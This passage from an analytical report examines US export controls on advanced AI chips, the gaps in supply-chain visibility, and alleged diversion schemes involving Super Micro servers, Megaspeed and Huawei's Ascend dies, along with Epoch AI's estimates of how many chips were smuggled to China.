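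The test can also apply to a distributor's customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises exporters to check the headquarters and ultimate parent of the end user as well as those of the immediate customer. If an American-owned distributor orders 50 servers for the Frankfurt subsidiary, the sale still needs a licence. BIS states this requirement without mentioning knowledge, so a seller that honestly missed the subsidiary's Shenzhen parent could still face civil liability.

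The test took effect on 17 November 2023, but a later change caused confusion about whether it still applied. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it decided that May not to enforce. Companies were unsure whether BIS had suspended the older requirement too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). GAO added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by deciding that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

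On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the government had in effect left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied, because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and BIS had suspended only that rule's new requirements. On 17 June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also covers servers and other products that contain the chips.

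Officials disagreed about whether the test had applied throughout. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of the administration spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had accidentally created a gap. They also disagreed about whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS maintains there was never a gap.

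BIS has the better legal argument, because the requirement dates from 2023 and was not new in the 2025 rule. But BIS had moved it into a section that the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote, then waited more than a year to explain that it was still in force. A company that misread the rules could still be liable for a civil violation, though BIS would count its good faith in its favour when setting the penalty. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that the company broke the law wilfully.

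BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that it did not define the term. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

### Owners on the Entity List

A company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with a different name unless another rule stops it. BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. According to BIS's summary in the Federal Register (2025), the rule would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies.

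BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again.

Suppose Alpha and Beta are on the Entity List, while Gamma and the buyer are not. The table shows how the rule would treat four ownership structures:

| Who owns the buyer | Ownership that counts | Would the rule restrict the buyer? |
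|---|---|---|
| Alpha owns 55% | 55% | Yes |
| Alpha owns 60% of Gamma, which owns 50% of the buyer | 50% | Yes |
| Alpha owns 30% and Beta owns 25% | 55% | Yes |
| Alpha owns 40%, and unlisted investors own the rest | 40% | No, but the seller has a red flag |

In the second case, Alpha's 60% stake makes Gamma a restricted company too, so all of Gamma's 50% stake counts, not just 60% of it, which would be 30% and below the limit. In the third case, a seller that checked each shareholder separately would wrongly clear the buyer.

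The 40% stake is too small to trigger the rule on its own, but a seller that knows about it cannot ignore it. BIS added a red flag with the rule and has suspended both. Under the red flag, a seller that knows its buyer has a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds. If the seller cannot find out, it must get any licence that a sale to the owner would require, unless an exception applies. The remaining 60% also matters, because another listed investor with 10% would bring the total to the 50% limit.

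The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test can give different results for the same buyer. A Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company would be outside the Affiliates Rule, but it needs a licence for advanced chips because its parent is headquartered in China. A company owned by a listed Singaporean firm could pass the headquarters test and still be restricted under the Affiliates Rule. The Affiliates Rule would also affect many goods besides chips.

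During the suspension, sellers still have to watch for links to listed companies. Other red flags include a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company or orders a product originally designed for one. A sale to an unlisted subsidiary is unlawful if the seller has no licence and knows that the goods are for the subsidiary's listed parent.

### Does the knowledge standard reward ignorance?

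A distributor that asks every reseller who will use the servers has to investigate any suspicious answers, while a distributor with the same customers that asks nobody finds nothing to investigate. BIS's ban on self-blinding does not fully solve this problem. It stops a firm from cutting off information that reaches it "in the normal course of business", but a distributor that has never collected its customers' sales records has not cut anything off.

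BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter definition, under which a seller would know a fact if a reasonable person in its position would think it "more likely than not". A seller whose evidence pointed to a 60% chance of diversion would have met that test, but might not meet the current one, which requires awareness of a "high probability". The proposal would also have protected sellers that reported their red flags to BIS and explained how they had resolved them.

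BIS argued that its proposed rewording of the definition only clarified existing practice, but many of the 18 comments it received called the change substantive. Commenters also found the reporting procedure too complicated, and some thought applying for a licence would be quicker. BIS withdrew the proposal in the Federal Register (2006), so the older definition remains.

Strict liability for resale would go further and make the chip maker responsible for any diversion, whatever it knew. There is a principled case for this. In the FedEx ruling, the D.C. Circuit cited an older Supreme Court decision that allows lawmakers to place the risk on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves". Chip makers have some of that opportunity because they can demand sales records from distributors and refuse to supply those that don't provide them.

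Chip makers have much less power over a reseller three sales later than over a direct buyer. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking every chip through every resale is not feasible, partly because it would require access to foreign companies' records. Under strict liability, a maker could carry out every check BIS recommends and still be penalized because a company it never dealt with lied. The only sure way to avoid this would be to stop selling through resellers, which would also cut off the universities and small companies that buy from them lawfully.

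A duty to make reasonable inquiries lies between these two positions. The 2004 proposal would have held a manufacturer of custom equipment to a higher standard than a distributor of ordinary goods. BIS now takes a similar approach to AI hardware by treating an unknown user or parent company as a red flag. A server maker therefore takes a greater legal risk than a cable maker does by not asking who the user is.

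The current standard is less effective against false answers. If a distributor invents a believable customer, with a working website and an address at a real data centre, the maker may have no red flag to investigate, and BIS's guidance allows the maker to rely on what the distributor said.

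## Why do firms rarely see past their direct suppliers and customers?

A server maker can usually name its distributors and sometimes their resellers, but rarely the users, even when nobody is lying. Upstream, a buyer knows who sold it a circuit board but often not who made the chips on it. Most of the causes of this limited visibility are ordinary features of trade, which smugglers exploit.

### No contract and little reason to share

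A contract gives rights only to the companies that sign it. If a server maker sells to a distributor and the distributor sells to a reseller, the maker can ask the reseller who its customers are, but the reseller has no duty to answer. The maker can require the distributor to put the same terms in its own contracts. But if the reseller breaks those terms, normally only the distributor can sue, and it may choose not to because it doesn't want to lose a good customer.

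Firms in the middle also have a commercial reason not to reveal their suppliers and customers. Suppose a distributor buys a server from its maker for $300,000 and sells it to a university for $330,000. If the maker learns the university's name, it can offer the next server directly for $315,000. The maker and the university each gain $15,000, and the distributor loses the sale. A parts supplier may hide the name of the factory it buys from for the same reason.

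In a 2024 survey for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, one American company said its suppliers "may consider detailed component information proprietary and refuse to share it". Companies that answered McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025) said they had little contact with tier-two suppliers partly because their direct suppliers were reluctant to introduce them. They also blamed a lack of staff, suitable technology and interest from senior managers.

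### Parts in a distributor's stock

Distributors often buy stock before they have a customer for it. Suppose one receives two shipments of 500 identical accelerator cards, stores them together, and sells 40 cards to a reseller. The invoice lists only the model and quantity. If two of those 40 cards later turn up in China, the maker can use their serial numbers to identify the distributor. But the distributor cannot trace them to the reseller unless it recorded the serial numbers at the time of sale.

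Cheaper chips are harder to trace because thousands may carry the same batch code. Tracing a chip back to its manufacturer is also hard. BIS found that a chip often has no visible feature showing which company fabricated it or where, and the firm that designed it may have hired any of several foundries. A manufacturer that buys chips through a distributor may not have a purchase record from the chip company.

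### One company with several names

A seller that does get a name still has to work out which company it belongs to. A Chinese firm's legal name is in Chinese characters, and the firm may use several English versions of it. A company called 東方 ("east") could appear as Dongfang in Shanghai, Tung Fong in Hong Kong, or Oriental or Eastern on an invoice. Screening software that looks for one spelling can miss the others, and accepting looser matches will flag many unrelated companies.

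One case involved Arrow Electronics, a Colorado company that is one of the few major distributors of AI hardware. On 8 October 2025, BIS added Arrow's Chinese trading company and several Hong Kong names to the Entity List. Investigators had recovered drones used by Iran-backed groups and traced American components in them to sales connected with these companies, according to a Reuters story carried by NewsX. Arrow said its units had fully complied with US rules (Bloomberg, *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist*, 2025).

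BIS lifted the restrictions by letter nine days after the listing and formally removed the names on 10 November. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) explains that BIS had listed six of Arrow's names as aliases of Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd., a company with no connection to Arrow. That company is still on the list. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS said only that the committee in charge of the list had acted on information the agency received.

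If Caixin is right, BIS, which keeps the list, confused two companies with almost the same name. Sellers now have to tell them apart, because one is an ordinary distributor and sales to the other require a licence. The removal does not explain how the components reached the drones. MLex's *US removes Chinese electronics company from entity list* (2025) reports that BIS said Arrow's units posed no national security threat, but also obtained commitments from them to improve their export compliance.

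### Routes that change faster than the map

A map of buyers and sellers goes out of date as firms change partners, and export controls give some of them a reason to change quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted chip sales to Russia. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has export figures from the American chipmakers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose products kept appearing in Russian weapons.

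The four companies together exported more than 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, almost 12 times as many to Armenia, and 2.4 times as many to Turkey. These figures do not prove that any particular shipment went on to Russia, and a large multiple can come from a tiny starting number. But a compliance officer using a customer map from 2021 would have had little reason to look at Kazakhstan.

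Russia regained most of its supply through the new routes. The subcommittee cites research by the Kyiv School of Economics on Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", which include chips and other components. These imports averaged $1.04 billion a month before the restrictions, fell to $565 million a month in the six months after, and recovered to $932 million a month in January to October 2023.

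### Resellers with little to lose

Nvidia or Dell would lose a great deal by breaking US export law, because they have American offices, bank accounts and executives and need US technology. A five-person reseller in Hong Kong may have no US ties except the goods it is about to sell. BIS can fine it or put it on the Entity List, but the fine is hard to collect, and the owner can register a new company within days. The reseller also knows that the maker has no contract with it and may never learn its name.

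This weakens the promises that makers ask distributors to pass down the chain, because the last firm to sign may be the least afraid of breaking them. TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions* describes servers that reached Chinese universities and research centres through 11 resellers in China. Daniel Gerkin, a trade lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, said one possible explanation was that it is hard to see from one vendor to the next.

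### How small gaps multiply

Suppose a manufacturer has 200 direct suppliers, each of those has 100 suppliers, and each of those has 50. Suppose also that the manufacturer has a 70% chance of getting reliable information about any one link between a buyer and a seller. To trace a part back to tier three, it needs that information for all three links.

| How far back | Number of paths | Chance of seeing the whole path | Visible paths on average |
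|---|---|---|---|
| Tier one | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Tier two | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 0.7² = 49% | 9,800 |
| Tier three | 20,000 × 50 = 1,000,000 | 0.7³ ≈ 34% | 343,000 |

A manufacturer that knows all its direct suppliers would still see only 49% of the paths to tier three, because two uncertain links remain. Seeing 90% of the three-link paths in the table would require a disclosure rate of about 97% at every link.

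The million paths lead to fewer than a million companies, since many suppliers buy from the same firms. The starting number of 200 may also be high for a chip designer. *Unlocking Supply Chain Economic Value Through Multi-Tier Supplier Network Visibility* (Cermeño and Rodas, 2026), a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a commercial dataset that lists 37 direct suppliers for Nvidia and 80 for Intel. With 37, the example gives 185,000 third-tier paths, which is still far too many to check by hand.

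The calculation also assumes that each link is visible or hidden independently of the others. In practice, a direct supplier that won't name its own suppliers hides 5,000 third-tier paths at once.

Downstream, the numbers start smaller but grow in the same way. A server maker with five distributors, each selling to 200 resellers with 50 customers apiece, has 50,000 possible users. It knows its five distributors well, but the user who matters for the licence is one of the 50,000.

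### What companies know about their suppliers

Recent surveys show that visibility falls sharply after tier one, though they measure it differently. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of 100 companies, 95% could see risks at their direct suppliers, but only 42% could see them at tier two or beyond. More companies, 58%, had mapped their tier-two suppliers, but fewer than half had regular contact with them.

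The trend is less clear. In a conference presentation, McKinsey (2024) reported that visibility at tier two and beyond had fallen by seven percentage points in a year, based on 88 respondents. The next survey found a 22-point rise in the share of companies that could see their tier-two suppliers. McKinsey attributed this partly to tariffs, because importers had to show where their parts came from. With samples this small, the seven-point fall could easily be chance. The later rise is harder to dismiss as chance, and it suggests that companies look further when a rule requires them to prove something.

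The *MESH Supply Chain Resilience Report 2025* (2025) by BSI, Britain's national standards body, found that 38% of respondents had limited visibility into tier two and beyond. In a much larger survey of 2,805 organisations by Achilles, which sells supplier-risk services, only 6.2% reported full visibility into tiers two and three, according to Procurement and Supply's *Why procurement must redefine supplier risk management in 2026* (2026). Achilles benefits if companies worry about this, but the wording probably explains much of the difference from McKinsey's 42%, since a company that knows a few of its tier-two suppliers well could count in McKinsey's figure but not in Achilles's.

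All these surveys rely on companies' opinions of their own knowledge. BIS put a more specific question to 97 companies that use mature-node chips, the older and cheaper types found in cars, medical devices and factory machines. The companies had almost $3 trillion in combined annual revenue. BIS wanted to know whether their products contained chips made by Chinese-owned foundries in China:

- 44% could not tell.
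- 38% said that some of their products did.
- 17% could say that none did.

The companies in the government survey were large, so smaller firms probably know less. Even companies that supplied the US defence industry could name the Chinese foundry for only 23% of the defence products that contained or probably contained Chinese-made chips. Knowing the seller's nationality would not have helped much, because nearly all of the Chinese-made chips came from American or European designers.

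The survey may overstate the problem for AI hardware. A car contains more than 1,700 chips, many worth very little, while an AI server contains a handful of accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each. Recording where each accelerator goes therefore costs less relative to its value. Exporters also have more reason to ask about their customers than the surveyed companies had to ask about origin. However, exporters have to look downstream, where some buyers have a reason to hide.

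### What four chipmakers knew about their distributors

The Senate subcommittee looked downstream and concluded that the four chipmakers could have seen more than they did. In early 2024 BIS gave each company customs data and asked it to compare the names with its distribution records, including, where available, records of its distributors' customers. All four found buyers that might be diverting chips to Russia. Similar data had been on the market for months, and the buyers' names were already in the companies' records, but nobody had compared the two.

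The subcommittee also examined how the companies responded to Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that recovers weapons from battlefields and asks manufacturers where they sold the parts. The subcommittee then compared how the companies checked their distributors.

| Company | Response to tracing requests | Checks on distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Answered in three to four months, with the distributor and intended user where it had them | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor every year |
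| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 | Same as AMD, with annual audits of all distributors planned from fiscal 2025 |
| Intel | Answered 31, taking from one to 14 months | No routine audits for export controls |
| Texas Instruments | Had sent no findings by July 2024, after more than 100 requests | No routine audits for export controls |

AMD's answers show that a chipmaker can sometimes name a buyer one or two steps away. When Intel was asked about its distributors in one case, it pointed to the list on its public website.

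In July 2023, an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of companies and photographs of boxes that a customer of its largest distributor was supposedly sending to Russia. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer. Its contracts allowed it to audit its distributors, but it did not audit this one to find out whether other customers were doing the same. It also sold chips on its website without asking buyers who would use them. When BIS asked about one suspicious buyer, the company could say only that the buyer had ticked a box stating that the chips were not for military use.

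The companies told the subcommittee that diversion did not come mainly from their direct customers. The subcommittee replied that diversion must then come from those customers' own customers, which made the distributors' checks more important. That reply is fair but incomplete, because an audit can show whether a distributor asks its resellers about their customers, but not whether the resellers tell the truth.

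The firms also had little reason to fear a penalty for not looking. In December 2024 the subcommittee published a second report, this one on BIS. The report found that BIS had never brought a case against a company based on the "high probability" part of its definition of knowledge, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement of Export Controls*. A chipmaker deciding whether to pay for more audits could therefore reasonably conclude that the risk of a penalty was small.

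Analog Devices chose to look past its direct customers. After an internal review, it stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to study distributors' sales and stock. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the company's 2023 fiscal year.

### Where companies have traced deeper tiers

Toyota has seen much further up its supply chain than most manufacturers. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 stopped production at many Japanese factories, Toyota discovered that direct suppliers it had thought were independent of each other relied on the same plants further up the chain. One was a chip factory in Naka owned by Renesas, a major maker of chips for cars. Toyota identified more than 1,200 parts and materials at risk, then built a database of suppliers several tiers away to find out quickly which parts the next disaster would affect.

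Toyota could do this because its suppliers depend on it for years of repeat business. A direct supplier risks losing the next contract if it refuses to name its sources, and it can in turn pressure its own suppliers. The suppliers also benefited, because Toyota may help repair a factory it knows about.

Companies that trace conflict minerals have a different advantage, because almost all the ore passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners, even though there are many thousands of mines and component makers. A 2010 US law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold that may come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where mining has financed armed groups.

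An industry programme audits the smelters and publishes the results. Each manufacturer asks its suppliers which smelters their metal came from, they ask their own suppliers, and the names come back up the chain. A supplier can name the smelters without revealing which companies it buys from, so it keeps its trade secrets. But in 2014, the first year of reporting, GAO estimated that about two-thirds of companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region.

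The AI hardware supply chain has powerful companies and chokepoints, but most are upstream of the resellers that might break export controls. Nvidia has power over its direct customers but much less over later resellers. Unlike Toyota's suppliers, a reseller planning one large illegal sale does not care about winning the next contract.

The AI hardware supply chain runs through TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, a smaller group than the smelters. But an auditor at a smelter checks where the ore came from, which stays true wherever the metal goes next. An auditor at TSMC could confirm who designed a chip but not who will use it in two years, and TSMC says it has limited visibility into what happens to its chips after delivery.

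The closest downstream equivalent to smelters is the small group of large distributors. Each accelerator card has a serial number, so a distributor could record which reseller received it, whereas metal can't be traced to its source once it has been smelted. However, server makers also sell through other channels, and those sales would not appear in the distributors' records.

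## Why did sellers' checks miss AI servers that were diverted to China?

A server maker usually checks an order in six steps, and most of the information comes from the customer.

| Step | What the seller does | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Collects registration papers, ownership details and a description of the business | The customer |
| End-user certificate | Gets a signed statement naming the user, the location and the purpose | The customer |
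| List screening | Compares the names of the buyer, recipient and user with the Entity List and similar lists | Government lists, for names the customer supplies |
| Red-flag review | Looks for warning signs, such as a new company placing a very large order | The customer's answers, the seller's own records and public sources |
| Licence | Applies to BIS if the destination, user or use requires it | Mostly the documents above, plus what the government knows |
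| Follow-up | Sometimes calls the user or visits the site | The seller's own staff, though the customer may arrange the visit |

A false name in the certificate affects every later step. If the customer names a respectable Singapore company that knows nothing about the order, the screening software will check that company and find nothing against it. The seller will probably discover the lie only if it contacts the company independently of the customer.

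A site visit may not catch diversion if it has another purpose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's study of chip smuggling, quotes a news report about a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site, where they wanted to make sure the installation was sound.

Super Micro, the Californian server maker, was the seller in three US cases where these steps failed or nearly failed. The Justice Department does not name the seller in the second case, but the trade magazine CRN identified it from a server model number.

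| | ALX Solutions | $170 million order | $2.5 billion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller had on file | Names of customers in Singapore and Japan | A signed certificate and the name of a Thai company | Papers naming a Southeast Asian company as the user, and leases for data-centre space |
| Where its view ended | At ALX, its direct customer (tier one) | At an American broker (tier one) | At the Southeast Asian company (tier one) |
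| Who raised the alarm | US officials, after the sales | Staff at the seller and Nvidia, and an anonymous informant | The seller's compliance staff, whom insiders allegedly overrode |
| State of the case | Two people charged in 2025 | Three people charged in March 2026 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |

### A Californian buyer with customers abroad

ALX Solutions, a Californian company, bought servers and chips and exported them itself. According to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, a Reuters story, ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024. It declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. Exporters did not need a licence to send H100s to either country at the time, so BIS had no reason to review the sales in advance.

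A 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million named a customer in Singapore. A US official later found that no such company existed at the address, according to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*. Super Micro could have learned this before the sale by sending someone to the address.

Other evidence was harder for a seller to get. The U.S. Department of Justice says ALX made more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and that the supposed recipients never paid for the goods. Coinlive reports that the money came from Hong Kong and mainland China. ALX's bank records would have shown this, but a supplier does not normally see its customer's records.

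ALX's founders set up the company shortly after the United States began requiring licences for the chips, a warning sign that Super Micro could have seen. But these sales took place before May 2025, when BIS published its red flag about customers that had not bought chips before October 2022.

The number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s in this case, perhaps because it assumes the 200 are servers with eight GPUs each. The invoice fits the higher number better, since 200 H100s at $30,000 each would cost only $6 million. This account of ALX rests on accusations in a criminal complaint, not on a court's findings.

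### The order that two companies stopped

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a hardware distributor in the US state of Georgia, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that he and two partners intended the chips for China. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and he paid more than $20 million in advance.

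In January 2024, English asked the seller to add his partners to an email thread about its upcoming compliance review. The seller's staff noticed that one partner's company was in China. They also thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread.

Nvidia then did its own review of the order and could not verify the user in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Super Micro put the order on hold and refunded the advance. Early that year, an anonymous informant also sent BIS screenshots of emails about the deal. In April, English tried again with a second Thai company and another signed certificate, but that attempt also failed.

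The certificates did not stop either order. Prosecutors quote a group chat from June 2023 in which one partner told English that "they" needed more details about his company, customers and revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." CRN also describes a message that could help his defence, in which English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. All three men are presumed innocent.

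Super Micro's staff were alert, but a careless email also helped them. Nvidia was one tier further from the user, yet it tried to verify the user for itself, and its check did not depend on a mistake by the buyer.

### Insiders at the server maker

In the largest case, some of the people accused of hiding the buyers worked for the seller, Super Micro. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun, who was also accused, was an outside broker.

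According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if the company would use them itself. The company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

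Company-1 may have looked credible as a buyer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identifies it as a Bangkok company that was central to Thailand's national AI effort.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and they held shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had room for all the servers it was buying.

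When Super Micro audited a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025, the group allegedly set out non-working replicas in place of servers that were already in China. It prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. This can fool an inspector who counts boxes on an agreed date, but it would be harder to do if inspectors came unannounced or checked the location of the chips themselves.

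On 8 December 2026, prosecutors extended the case to a second group of buyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly ordered servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers.

Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

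The staff had therefore stopped the right company, but a hold on a company does not block orders placed under a different name. The licence requirement of November 2026 would not necessarily catch such an order either. It covers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so sales to most of the destinations named in these three cases would have needed a BIS licence, but it does not cover Japan.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Megaspeed has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Despite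 Sun's plea, prosecutors still have to prove their case against the others.

### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by its speed on 8-bit numbers, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

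Epoch used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains. Epoch added up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

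| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 187,500 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch's middle assumption is 25%. Epoch has no direct evidence for this rate and bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

Two cases also make up 89% of the total in the list of allegations. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Megaspeed number is particularly weak because it comes from a gap in the records. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached China.

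The second method starts with vendors inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. With numbers near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch then added chips that users had smuggled in themselves, without buying from vendors. It assumed vendors handled about 82% of all the smuggled chips, which would raise the example to about 146,000.

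Most of the evidence for this method comes from journalists, who spoke to only some of the vendors they found. Fewer journalists reported vendor numbers in 2025, so the estimate for that year is less certain. The method can also count a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another.

The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch averaged the two, giving more weight to the first, and acknowledges that this narrowed the range. The two methods also share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared none.

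Earlier estimates of the same order of magnitude are not independent of Epoch's either. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch borrowed from its model of the Chinese market. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the think tank's work. If the assumptions about vendors are wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The least uncertain part of Epoch's conclusion is that smuggling was large, since the Super Micro charges alone involve billions of dollars.

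### How good is the sellers' defence?

Nvidia told CRN that the $170 million case showed that "our due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers received no GPUs from it. That is fair for that order, but one failed attempt doesn't show how many others succeeded. Super Micro was supplying ALX during the same months that it turned English away. The checks stopped a buyer who copied a Chinese company into his emails, but missed one whose account stayed consistent.

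Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, and promised to find out whether Megaspeed had. Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, so an outside investigation would be more convincing than Nvidia's own. The Attorney General has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

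Super Micro says its own people deceived it. It is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Its independent directors have hired a law firm and a consultancy to investigate. But the company received the money from the sales, and Liaw sat on its board. Because BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, Super Micro could face a civil case even if its compliance staff acted in good faith.

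Prosecutors in Singapore also treat sellers as victims. They have charged three people with fraud for telling Dell that a company called Aperia would use servers that went elsewhere, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The Edge Singapore reports that prosecutors have not accused Dell, Super Micro, Asustek or Nvidia of wrongdoing. In Taiwan, prosecutors have also charged people from the sellers. The nine defendants include one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

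The sellers' best argument is that most of their customers are honest. If smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, a compliance officer who believes the paperwork will usually be right, and most visits to users would be to lawful data centres. But a few very large orders account for most of the alleged smuggling, so a seller could cover much of it by checking those orders in person. Their share may be exaggerated, though, because large schemes are easier for investigators to notice.

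The US cases are a biased sample in another way, because American prosecutors can most easily arrest people who live in the United States or travel there. Liaw, English and the two people in the ALX case all lived in the United States, and agents arrested Sun in California. Chang and Shao are still abroad. In early October 2026 prosecutors charged another Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

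A compliance officer who learned only from these cases might therefore focus too much on American brokers and too little on resellers in Hong Kong or Kuala Lumpur with no American staff. Public records can reveal some of those resellers, as C4ADS has shown by tracing chips through them. The cases also over-represent people who discussed their plans in text messages, because prosecutors drew much of their evidence from those messages.

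## How do chip foundries and packagers check whose chip they are making?

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's accelerators can design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. If the company is on the Entity List, it can place the order through another firm. The foundry deals with that firm and has the design, but it may not know who will use the chip.

### The dies inside Huawei's processors

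In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, found a die from TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. A die is the bare piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which sells machines for mining cryptocurrency. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

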